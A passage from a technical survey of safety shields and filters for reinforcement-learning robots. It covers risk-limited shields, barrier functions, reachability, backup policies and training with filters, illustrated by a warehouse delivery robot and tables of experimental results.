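Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can keep the risk of a whole run within a limit and also leave alone every policy that already respects that limit. In a warehouse version of their counterexample, a robot ends up in aisle A or aisle B with equal probability. In each aisle it can drive through water or around it, and its chance of getting wet during the run must not exceed 50 percent. A policy that drives through the water in only one of the aisles respects the limit, but a policy that does so in both gets wet every time. When the robot heads for the water in aisle A, the shield cannot tell what the policy would have done in aisle B. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with an acceptable policy. If it allows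 the action, it must block the water in aisle B, which interferes with the acceptable policy that drives through the water only there.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An *optimistic* shield adds up the risk the policy has taken so far and steps in only once the total exceeds the limit. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it cannot guarantee that risk stays within the limit. A *pessimistic* shield provides that guarantee by assuming the worst about everything the policy might have done elsewhere, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a shield that tolerates no risk.

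A *saturated* shield fixes in advance which risks it allows, such as the water in aisle A but not in aisle B, and it allows as many as the limit permits. Heck and colleagues approximate one from logs of earlier runs. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the logged choices one by one, allowing each one only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still respects the limit. The shield can also learn from new runs, but it may update only between runs. If it updated during a run, it could allow the water in whichever aisle the robot was in, and the total risk would again be 100 percent.

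The table compares this shield with a standard one that limits how much risk each action adds. The agents were trained only to maximize reward. Each cell gives the probability of a violation and, in brackets, the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Limit on each action | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery, small map | 5% | 24.0% | 0.1% (21%) | 5.0% (26%) |
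| Drone delivery, small map | 20% | 24.0% | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 47.9% (100%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| Drone delivery, large map | 20% | 91.2% | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) |

The standard shield often blocked nearly every risky action or none of them. On the large map, it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the shield built from logs, but nothing guaranteed this beforehand. Even the slowest of the new shields handled about 700 checks per second, more than the 50 commands per second that the quadruped's walking policy issues. But the largest model had only about 87,000 states.

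Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat the limit as a budget that the robot spends along the way. With a remaining budget $b$, the policy chooses an action and also divides the budget among the possible next states, so that

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; b(s') \le b, \qquad b(s') \ge p_{\min}(s').$$

If the robot is already wet, $p_{\min}$ is 1, so that state needs a budget of 1. If the delivery robot starts with a budget of 0.05 and cuts the first corner, the condition becomes $0.04 \times 1 + 0.96\,b' \le 0.05$, which leaves it a budget $b'$ of about 0.01 if it stays dry. Cutting the second corner would require a budget of 0.04, so the robot has to go wide there and at the third corner.

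Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this shield guarantees the limit without ruling out any acceptable policy. This result is compatible with the impossibility result because the policy gives the shield more information. In the two-aisle warehouse, the policy might assign a budget of 1 to aisle A and 0 to aisle B before the robot reaches either. An existing policy does not output these budgets, so another component has to choose them. The experiments used a heuristic.

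### When nobody knows the probabilities

The most common objection to shields is that they need an accurate model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* concedes that some model is unavoidable, since without one there is no way to tell which actions are safe. The model can be approximate, though, if the shield accounts for the uncertainty.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this by estimating each transition probability from samples and giving the shield a confidence interval for it. Suppose the robot has driven past the wet patch 100 times without slipping. The best estimate of the slip probability is 0, but the 95 percent confidence interval extends to 3.6 percent, and the shield uses that worst case. The intervals must be wider if all of them are to be correct at once. In a model with 1,000 unknown transitions, the upper limit after the same 100 passes is about 10 percent.

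The experiments compared these robust shields with one that uses the best single estimates, in simulated tasks such as a version of Pac-Man. Each shield learned from 10 to 20,000 samples of every action in every state. When samples were scarce, agents using the single-estimate shield earned high rewards but often broke the limit. Agents using the robust shields stayed within the limit, and their rewards approached those earned under a shield with perfect knowledge as the number of samples grew. In one task, though, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no robust shield could satisfy the limit. The safety figures come from only 15 test episodes per configuration and three training seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

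The method has to sample every action in every state, including driving at full speed towards the water, so it draws its samples from a simulator. The guarantee therefore applies only to the simulator. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the true probability can lie outside the interval no matter how many samples the engineer collects.

### Late and incomplete observations

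A shield with a correct model can still have outdated information about the robot's position. Suppose the robot is on the slippery floor again, with 5 free cells, and the shield receives its position one step late. The shield can use the last commanded speed to calculate most of the movement since that position was measured, but not whether the robot slid an extra cell. It therefore has to assume 4 free cells. Speed 2 needs 5, so the shield now allows only speed 1.

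*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) builds shields that guarantee safety under such delays and proposes two strategies for keeping interference low. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the same approach, explains that the game has to include the worst-case delay. It defines the *controllability* of a state as the longest delay under which the state still counts as safe. The further the robot is from the water, the longer the delay it can tolerate. The shields were tested in the CARLA driving simulator, where they had to prevent collisions with pedestrians and with other cars at intersections.

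A robot may never find out exactly where a hazard is. If it has been told that there is water in aisle 2 or aisle 3, but not which, an absolute guarantee of safety requires the shield to block both aisles until a sensor detects which one is wet. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested shields in tasks with this kind of uncertainty and rare rewards. The shields kept the agents safe and could speed up learning and improve the final policy.

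Carr and colleagues also report that, in the tasks they tested, agents remained safe after initial training with a shield, so an overly cautious shield can eventually be switched off. This may not hold for other tasks, because a policy that has always trained with a shield may never have learned what to do in the states the shield kept it out of. If a rule must never be broken, the shield should stay on.

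### Limits on acceleration and jerk

Staying out of the water may not be enough if the robot is carrying open cups, because sudden changes in movement can spill them. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, extend the safety game to rules about speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. With one time unit per step and positions $x_t$, jerk is

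$$x_t - 3x_{t-1} + 3x_{t-2} - x_{t-3}.$$

A rule about jerk involves four consecutive positions. The shield stores three of them and gets the fourth from the proposed move. Cano and colleagues prove that a shorter memory is not enough in general.

Such a rule can change which actions are safe. Suppose a jerk limit lets the delivery robot's acceleration change by at most 1 per step. The robot is moving at speed 1 on a floor that is not slippery, with 4 free cells ahead. The braking rule alone lets it accelerate to speed 2, because it would then need only 3 cells to stop. But with the jerk limit, the robot can't brake in the step after it accelerates, because its acceleration can drop only from +1 to 0. It has to move at speed 2 once more before it can slow to 1, so it needs $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$ cells. A shield that includes the jerk limit therefore blocks the acceleration.

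The longer memory makes the game much larger. A grid with 1,000 positions has $10^{12}$ possible sequences of four positions, although a robot could physically produce only a small share of them. Cano and colleagues solve the game in stages. They first discard the positions from which the robot can't avoid the obstacle, then the sequences that break the speed limit or inevitably lead to breaking it, then those that do the same for the acceleration limit, and so on.

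The staged method took 24 seconds for a simulated vehicle that moved on a 540-by-120 grid and had limits on the first four derivatives of its position. Solving the whole game at once exceeded the 60-second time limit. With a faster vehicle and looser limits on its movement, the staged method eliminated fewer sequences early and also exceeded the time limit.

This growth is a serious obstacle for robots with many joints. Pranger and Könighofer's tool also stores every state explicitly, which limits it to small state spaces. For continuous motion, some shields check at runtime whether a backup controller could still recover, instead of using a table.

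### Safe but unable to finish

A shield that enforces only $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{wet}$ lets the robot wait at the edge of the water. It also lets the robot drive into a one-way aisle whose only exit is flooded, as long as it can stop before reaching the water. The robot then stays dry but can no longer make any deliveries.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from a restricted form of LTL called GR(1). A GR(1) specification requires certain guarantees to hold as long as its assumptions about the environment do. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include conditions that must come true again and again, such as $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\textit{shelf}$ for a robot that keeps making deliveries. Software can solve the resulting game in polynomial time, whereas the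 same problem for full LTL takes doubly exponential time.

The shield blocks any action that might leave the robot unable to reach its goals, so it would keep the robot out of the one-way aisle. But it does not make the robot pursue those goals. A policy that keeps the robot at the charging station forever still passes every check, because the robot could still reach the shelf from there.

The guarantees no longer hold when an assumption is false. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because it could ignite the gas. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the original shield's behaviour is undefined.

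Their system watches for such events, pauses the agent and repairs the specification. A program that learns logical rules from examples first weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. A second program checks whether any controller could still meet all the guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If none could, the first program also weakens the guarantees, and the system computes a new shield. In simulations of the pump and of the Atari game Seaquest, agents with these adaptive shields earned nearly the best possible reward and complied fully with the logical rules.

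Compliance means less if the repair has weakened a guarantee meant to prevent harm. When high water and methane occur together, at least one of the pump's two rules must be relaxed, and letting the mine flood is very different from risking an explosion. An engineer using this method should therefore exclude any avoidance constraint from repair, so that only the delivery goals can change. If water then blocks every route to the shelf, the robot waits and the delivery fails.

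## How are continuous robot motions kept inside a safe set?

The shields described so far look up each action in a table of states. A real robot can be any distance from the water and drive at any speed up to its maximum, so a safety filter has to calculate which commands are safe instead. Engineers mainly do this with control barrier functions, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability or backup policies. All three are ways to find the continuous counterpart of the discrete game's winning region.

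### A speed limit that depends on distance

A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ is a function of the robot's state $x$ that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state some available command $u$ satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (Their general definition also allows certain increasing functions of $h$ on the right-hand side.) The value of $h$ may fall quickly when the robot is far from the boundary, but only slowly near it, and not at all on the boundary itself.

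Suppose the delivery robot follows velocity commands instantly, and let $h$ be its distance $d$ from the wet patch. Driving towards the patch at speed $v$ reduces $d$ at the rate $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha d$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and the robot 0.5 m from the patch, the limit is 0.5 m/s. If the policy requests 1.0 m/s, the filter sends 0.5 m/s. A robot that keeps driving at the limit is $0.5\,e^{-t}$ metres from the patch after $t$ seconds, so it is 2.5 cm away after three seconds and never reaches the patch.

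When the robot can move in several directions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the allowed command nearest to the policy's command $u_\pi$:

$$\min_u \ \tfrac12\|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

If the policy also requests 0.3 m/s sideways, parallel to the edge of the patch, the filter doesn't change the sideways velocity because it doesn't affect the distance to the edge. Ames and colleagues note that with one constraint and no limits on the command, the solution is an explicit formula, so this check takes very little computing time.

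The main theorem is that if $h$ is a control barrier function whose gradient is never zero on the boundary of the safe set, then any controller that satisfies the barrier condition and varies smoothly enough with the state keeps the robot inside it. This holds whatever policy produced the original command.

The condition also helps the robot recover from small errors. If it has slipped 0.1 m into the patch, $h$ is −0.1 and has to rise at 0.1 m/s or faster, so the filter drives the robot out even if the policy commands it to stand still. But a constant push can prevent a full recovery. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that with disturbances the guarantee applies to a relaxed version of the safe set. If a sloping floor carries the robot towards the water at up to 0.1 m/s, the robot could settle 0.1 m inside the patch, so the engineer would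 have to place the boundary 0.1 m before the water.

The constant $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. With $\alpha = 1$, a robot commanded to drive at 1.0 m/s has to start slowing down 1 m away, but with $\alpha = 5$ it can wait until it is 0.2 m away. A high $\alpha$ requires a fast control loop, because a robot that holds one command for a time $\Delta t$ can cover a fraction $\alpha\,\Delta t$ of the remaining distance. With $\alpha = 5$, that fraction is 10 percent at 50 commands a second but 125 percent at four, so the robot would drive into the water. A high $\alpha$ also requires strong brakes, because a robot driving at the limit has to decelerate at $\alpha v$, which is 5 m/s² at a speed of 1.0 m/s.

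### Accounting for the brakes

A real robot can't change its speed instantly, so suppose the filter controls the acceleration $u$ instead. If $h$ is still the distance $d$, then $\dot h = -v$, which doesn't depend on $u$. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) points out that in such cases the condition allows either every command or none.

The solution for the delivery robot is to subtract its braking distance. If it can brake at up to $a$, the new function is

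$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With $a = 4$ m/s², the robot needs 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the water is 1.0 m away, the margin $h$ is 0.5 m. If the water is 0.4 m away, $h$ is −0.1 m and no command is safe, because the robot enters the water at about 0.9 m/s even with full braking.

The barrier condition now limits the acceleration of a robot that is moving towards the water:

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

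At 2 m/s and 1.0 m from the water, $\alpha = 1$ gives an acceleration limit of −3 m/s², so the filter brakes hard even though the robot could safely drive another half metre before braking. With $\alpha = 4$ the limit is 0, so the robot may keep its speed. When the margin is zero, the limit is $-a$ for any $\alpha$, which is full braking. The filter can therefore always find a command that meets the limit, as long as the robot starts with a margin of at least zero.

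All of this depends on the value of $a$. If the wheels are wet and the robot can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 1.0 m to stop from 2 m/s. The filter would still calculate a margin of 0.5 m when the true margin is zero.

### The best response to the worst case

The braking formula works for a robot on a straight line. For a robot that turns, slides and passes several obstacles, it can be very hard to find a valid $h$ by hand. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates one from the equations of motion. It starts with a margin $\ell(x)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is zero or negative in the forbidden set. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the robot will have from then on if the disturbances are as bad as possible and the robot responds as well as possible:

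$$V(x) = \min_{\text{disturbance}}\ \max_{\text{control}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(x_t).$$

If $V(x)$ is positive, the robot can stay out of the forbidden set. For the braking robot, the best response is full braking, and the smallest distance it reaches is $d - v^2/(2a)$. The calculation therefore gives the same function the engineer found by hand.

When time advances in steps and there are no disturbances, the value satisfies

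$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. This is the elimination procedure of the discrete game with distances in place of yes-or-no answers. The filter lets the policy act while the value is high enough and otherwise takes the action with the highest value.

An exact solution needs a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so Borquez and colleagues treated their quadruped as a single moving point. The Unitree G1 humanoid robot has 29 joints, which gives 58 joint positions and velocities. A grid with only ten values for each would have $10^{58}$ points.

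A neural network can approximate the value instead. In Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, a network called a critic learns a value $Q(z,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $z$, while a second network, the actor, learns to choose the safest action. The critic trains towards the target

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,\ell + \gamma\,\min\left\{\ell,\ Q(z',a')\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is the actor's choice there. Suppose the current margin is 0.5 m, the critic gives the next step a value of −0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.98. The target is −0.186, so the critic learns that this state is unsafe although the robot is still half a metre clear.

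Li's filter is *latent*, meaning that $z$ is a compressed summary of sensor data instead of a list of positions and speeds. Networks that stay fixed while the filter is trained extract features from camera images and laser scans, and the filter combines these features with measurements of the robot's joints. The filter therefore needs no obstacle map when it runs, though training needs the measured distance to the nearest obstacle.

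### A velocity filter for a humanoid

Li tested the method on the G1, which had to walk to a target without hitting a blue bin. The filter changes only the forward speed, the sideways speed and the turning rate. A separate walking controller, which in simulation was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, turns these into joint movements. The filter therefore doesn't have to model all 29 joints, but it can't correct a loss of balance or a swinging arm.

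The velocity commands came from a handwritten controller that sends the robot straight to the target, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter works with a learned navigation policy. The simulated rooms had up to two bins. On the real robot, Li tested the filters in ten fixed arrangements with a bin close to the direct path, both before and after fine-tuning them on 157 recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control.

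| Sensors used by the filter | Collisions in simulation | Collisions on the robot, before fine-tuning | Collisions on the robot, after | Target reached without a collision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Laser scanner | 20% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Both | 18% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

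The laser scanner helped more than the camera, probably because it measures distance directly. Li also tested versions that use a learned model to predict the next sensor summary before evaluating the action. On the real robot, the prediction step reduced the fine-tuned camera filter's collisions from five to four and made no difference to the other filters.

The filters clearly reduced collisions, but ten trials are too few to estimate precisely how often the best filters fail. One collision in ten trials is compatible with a true rate from 0.3 to 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The simulation figures are also slightly inconsistent. Li reports that 55 percent of runs without a filter succeeded and 49 percent had a collision, although by definition no run can count as both.

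### Checking for a way out

A filter with a backup policy doesn't need to calculate the whole safe set in advance. It only checks whether the robot could still recover after the next action:

1. It predicts what happens if the robot takes the policy's action once and then follows the backup policy.
2. It allows the action if the predicted path avoids the forbidden set and ends in an *invariant set*, a region where the backup policy can keep the robot safe indefinitely.
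3. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

For the delivery robot, the backup policy is full braking and the invariant set is standing still on a dry floor. Suppose the robot is 1.0 m from the water at 2 m/s, and the policy outputs an acceleration of 4 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. The robot would cover 0.22 m, reach 2.4 m/s and then need 0.72 m to stop. The total is 0.94 m, so the filter allows the action. At the next step the robot is 0.78 m from the water. Even holding its speed for another 0.1 seconds and then braking would take 0.96 m, so the filter brakes now and the robot stops 6 cm before the water. From the same starting state, the barrier filter with $\alpha = 1$ would have required braking at 3 m/s² immediately.

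Each action that the filter allows leaves the robot with a checked way to stop. If the next proposed action fails the check, the robot can follow the stopping plan it already has. The filter may be too cautious when the backup policy is limited. For example, a filter whose backup can only brake will block the robot from approaching a narrow unsafe patch, even if the robot could steer around it.

### When the dynamics are unknown

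*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) applies this idea to robots whose equations of motion are unknown. The method learns them with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error estimate, which is large where the model has little data. The shield predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for each step of the recovery. It allows the action only if every ellipsoid lies within the safe region and the last one lies within the invariant set.

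The engineer sets a risk tolerance for each step, and these tolerances add up to a limit on the risk for the whole run. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step, the robot has at least a 98 percent chance of staying safe for 200 steps and a 90 percent chance for 1,000 steps. Checking such a small risk by random sampling, at 99 percent confidence, would take about 46,000 simulated futures for each decision. The shield avoids this sampling by calculating the ellipsoids directly. In a test with a recovery horizon of 100 steps, the direct calculation was about 18 times as fast as using 5,000 samples.

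Goodall tested the shield in simulation with policies trained by reinforcement learning. The table compares the shield with two methods that train under a cost budget. Each cell gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of safe episodes at the end of training.

| Task | Recovery shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
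| Reach a target past an obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Move a cart while balancing a pole | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Hop forward on one leg | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The perfect safety scores came with a much lower return on the cart task, where the other methods earned about five times as much. The hopping result is also less impressive than it looks, because the shield intervened at every step and the backup controller chose every action in place of the learned policy. The return of 1,000 is the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps, with no credit for moving forward. Goodall concludes that the method depends heavily on the quality of the backup controller and the size of its invariant set, and that finding large invariant sets for complex robots remains an open challenge.

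The guarantee also requires the engineer to supply the backup controller and invariant set in advance, and the Gaussian process's error estimates to be correct. Early in training the estimates were wrong, and some violations occurred. The guarantee further assumes that the predicted states roughly follow a normal distribution. In the obstacle tasks, the predictions failed Goodall's statistical tests at more than half of the steps, although the deviations were small.

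### Learning the backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for a handmade backup controller by training two policies with reinforcement learning. The task policy maximises reward, while the backup policy minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. The backup policy's training doesn't discount later violations, so it avoids the weakness of ordinary discounted penalties. RECREG also tracks the state of an automaton, which lets it enforce rules about the order and timing of events.

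The shield allows an action $a$ at step $t$ if

$$\Pr(\text{violation} \mid a \text{ now, backup policy afterwards}) < \epsilon_t.$$

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the tolerances $\epsilon_t$ add up to at most $\epsilon$, and the backup policy is safe enough from the start, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The backup policy doesn't have to be optimal, but the shield has to evaluate the condition correctly. It can do this with known transition probabilities, with probabilities estimated from experience, or with a learned table of risks and no model.

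The table gives the share of safe episodes late in training, in small simulated environments.

| Task | Required | Known probabilities | Estimated probabilities | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 96.1% |
| Grid with coloured zones | 99% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 89.4% |

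When the probabilities were known, RECREG met every target within sampling error and earned higher returns than ProbShield, which divides a risk budget among the possible next states. On the coloured grid, RECREG's return was 26.3 and ProbShield's was 19.0.

When the probabilities were unknown, the method fell short in the larger environments. In Pac-Man, the version that estimated them came close to the required safety, but its normalised return was only 0.06, compared with 0.995 when they were known. The version without a model had a return of 0.91 but violated the rule in more than a tenth of episodes.

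The proof for estimated probabilities requires many visits to each combination of state and action. The required number grows with $(H/\epsilon')^2\,|S|$, where $H$ is how many steps ahead the shield looks, $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error and $|S|$ is the number of states. For 1,000 states, a horizon of 30 steps and an error of 0.01, this product is nine billion.

Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for camera images, which uses a learned model to predict what happens next. On PointGoal1, a navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium's predecessor Safety Gym, it reduced the violation rate from 5.6 to 0.5 percent, while the return fell from 22.2 to 17.3. This version used a tolerance of 1 percent per step in episodes of 1,000 steps. Those tolerances add up to far more than 100 percent, so the theorem provides no guarantee here and the only evidence for safety is experimental.

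### Choosing between the three

| | Control barrier function | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer must supply | Equations of motion and a valid $h$ | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances, or training data for a learned version | A predictive model, a backup policy and usually an invariant set |
| Computing cost | One small optimisation per command | Exponential in the number of state variables, but fast to look up afterwards | One or more simulated recoveries per command |
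| Conservatism | Depends on $h$ and $\alpha$ | Exact version keeps every state that is safe in the worst case | Blocks whatever the backup policy can't recover from |
| Guarantee | Holds if the model is right and commands stay within the robot's limits | Covers the worst modelled disturbance, but a learned value has no such guarantee | Depends on the prediction and the backup policy, and is often probabilistic |

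A barrier function is the obvious choice for a wheeled robot with a simple braking formula, because it takes little computation and an engineer can check it by hand. The exact Hamilton-Jacobi method makes sense when a few variables describe the motion well but no formula is available. Backup policies suit robots that have a reliable way to stop. A walking robot may not have one, because freezing its joints in mid-step can make it fall.

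### What if the learned safety value is wrong?

A critic that overestimates safety will allow actions that cause collisions, as happened in the G1 experiments. Before fine-tuning, the camera filter intervened in 49 percent of control steps, but the robot still hit the bin in eight of ten trials, so a high intervention rate does not show that a filter works.

A large margin can compensate for some of the error. Li trained the filters to keep the robot 1 m from obstacles. With the best-performing sensors, the fine-tuned filter let the robot come within 0.68 m of the bin's centre on average, so the robot regularly entered the zone the filter was trained to keep it out of. It collided only once in ten trials, because the zone was much larger than the bin. Fine-tuning on real data also helped, but only in situations similar to the recordings, and all the real trials used the same type of bin.

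A stronger remedy is to check the learned value with a simulation. If the robot has a reasonable model of its own motion, the filter can simulate the learned safety policy from the current state and see whether it avoids the obstacle and comes to rest. The network then only has to supply a candidate escape maneuver, and a bad one leads to an unnecessary stop instead of a collision. The guarantee then depends on the motion model and the obstacle's measured position, which engineers can test separately. The simulation doesn't help if the sensors miss the obstacle.

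### What if no command is allowed?

The optimisation problem in a barrier filter can have no solution, for example when $h$ does not account for the robot's physical limits. With $h = d$ and $\alpha = 5$, a robot approaching at 1.0 m/s would have to brake at 5 m/s², but the delivery robot can brake at only 4 m/s². *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* gives a general method for building barrier functions when commands affect $h$ only indirectly, as acceleration affects distance. It warns that the method may fail when commands have limits, a case it described in 2016 as an open question. The braking formula solves the problem for one robot on a straight line.

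Two rules can also conflict even when the robot could satisfy either one alone. Suppose the delivery robot is in a narrow aisle with water 0.5 m ahead and a forklift 0.5 m behind, driving toward it at 1.2 m/s. With $\alpha = 1$, the water limits the robot to 0.5 m/s, but it must drive at 0.7 m/s or more to stay far enough ahead of the forklift. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 allows any speed from 0.2 to 1.0 m/s, but only for a moment, because the space between the forklift and the water keeps shrinking.

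The engineer has to decide in advance what the robot does when no command satisfies every safety rule. The engineer can rank the rules and let the optimisation break the less important one by as little as possible, but that rule is then no longer guaranteed. For example, a robot caught between water and an approaching forklift would enter the water. Where feasible, it is better to keep the robot out of such situations by calculating the safe set for all the obstacles and physical limits together. A backup policy also helps because the robot can always follow its last checked plan when the optimisation has no solution, though that plan may no longer be safe if a forklift suddenly appears from a side aisle.

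A filter that always finds a solution can still leave the robot stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how such filters create new resting points that attract the robot from nearby states. Suppose the shelf is directly behind a wide puddle with a straight edge, and the policy always steers towards the shelf. The filter reduces the robot's forward speed as it approaches the water, while the sideways part of the command moves it to the point on the edge opposite the shelf. The robot stops there and returns if something pushes it slightly to one side. The planner has to send it a subgoal at the end of the puddle.

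## Should a policy be trained with its safety filter switched on?

Engineers can add a safety filter to a policy that was trained without one, but the robot then ends up in situations the policy never practised. If the filter slows the delivery robot near the water, for example, the policy may keep commanding full speed. Training with the filter lets the policy practise these situations, but the policy may come to depend on the filter and not learn to avoid hazards itself.

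*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured both effects on a simulated drone with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The drone had to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. The filter allowed a command only if the drone could still reach a safe region afterwards. Some versions of the training subtracted a correction penalty from the reward. This penalty was a weight times the squared difference between the policy's command and the filtered one. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of 250.

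| Training | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Adding the filter to the ordinary policy reduced its return by 10 percent. It also made the drone jitter, because the policy kept pushing the drone towards the boundary and the filter kept pushing it back. The policy trained with the filter and a weight of 1 did better with the filter on, but lost 85 percent of its return when the filter was off. With a weight of 10, the policy no longer depended on the filter to perform the task, but it still needed the filter for safety, since every policy in the experiment broke the constraints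 without it.

Training with the filter worked only slightly better than training with a well-chosen penalty. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the return from 264 to 316 out of 375, but a policy trained without the filter and with a penalty of 1 per violation reached 312.

### Why a filtered policy may learn no avoidance

As with a post-posed shield, training may not discourage unsafe requests. If the filter limits the delivery robot to 0.5 m/s, requests for 0.8 and 1.0 m/s earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

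A correction penalty restores the difference. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.09 for requesting 0.8 m/s and 0.25 for requesting 1.0 m/s, so training pushes the policy towards the limit. If the weight is too small, the task reward can still outweigh the penalty, which probably explains the drone's poor results with the filter off at weights of 0.1 and 1.

### Training with the filter, then removing it

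CBF-RL, a method from 2025, uses a control barrier function to teach the policy avoidance and then runs the robot without the filter. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a velocity $v$.
2. The filter calculates $v_{\text{safe}}$, the nearest velocity that satisfies the barrier condition. With one constraint this takes only a short formula, so thousands of simulated robots can train in parallel.
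3. The simulated robot moves at $v_{\text{safe}}$.
4. The software adds a barrier term to the task reward:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\{\dot h(v) + \alpha h,\ 0\} + e^{-\|v - v_{\text{safe}}\|^2/\sigma^2} - 1.$$

5. Reinforcement learning updates the policy using the total reward.

The first part of the barrier term measures how far the proposed action falls short of the barrier condition, and the rest penalizes the size of the correction. For the delivery robot with $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a proposed speed of 1.0 m/s at a distance of 0.5 m scores −1.13. At the same distance, 0.8 m/s scores −0.60 and 0.5 m/s scores 0. The policy receives this signal well before the robot reaches the water.

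The developers compared versions of the method on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

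When tested without the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. The barrier term accounts for almost all of the learned avoidance, and the difference between 92.7 and 91.9 percent could be chance. Training with the filter mattered more when the developers disturbed the robot's motion at random. Success fell to 91.7 percent for the policy trained with both the filter and the barrier term, and to 87.6 percent for the one trained with the barrier term alone.

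They also trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid and ran it without a filter. When the velocity command would have taken the robot into an obstacle, the policy changed the robot's speed and direction to go around it. A policy trained with a different barrier, which kept the swinging foot clear of the next step, climbed stairs with steps 30 cm high. A policy trained without that barrier clipped the steps and stumbled. These hardware tests were demonstrations, and they did not measure a collision rate.

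### What does removing the filter gain?

*HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) points out that a runtime filter needs a simplified model of the robot and often an optimisation solver. Removing the filter saves this computation. It also keeps noisy position estimates from going directly into a safety calculation, where they can cause abrupt corrections. *CBF-RL* argues that a policy trained on noisy observations can learn to handle the noise.

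Their other argument concerns conservatism. A policy trained without the barrier drives straight at an obstacle until the filter slows it down, whereas one trained with it can go around early. This supports training with the filter but doesn't justify removing it afterwards. In the point-robot test, removing the filter from the policy trained with both components increased failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000 environments. It also saved little computation, because that filter was a single formula.

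### Why good tests are not a guarantee

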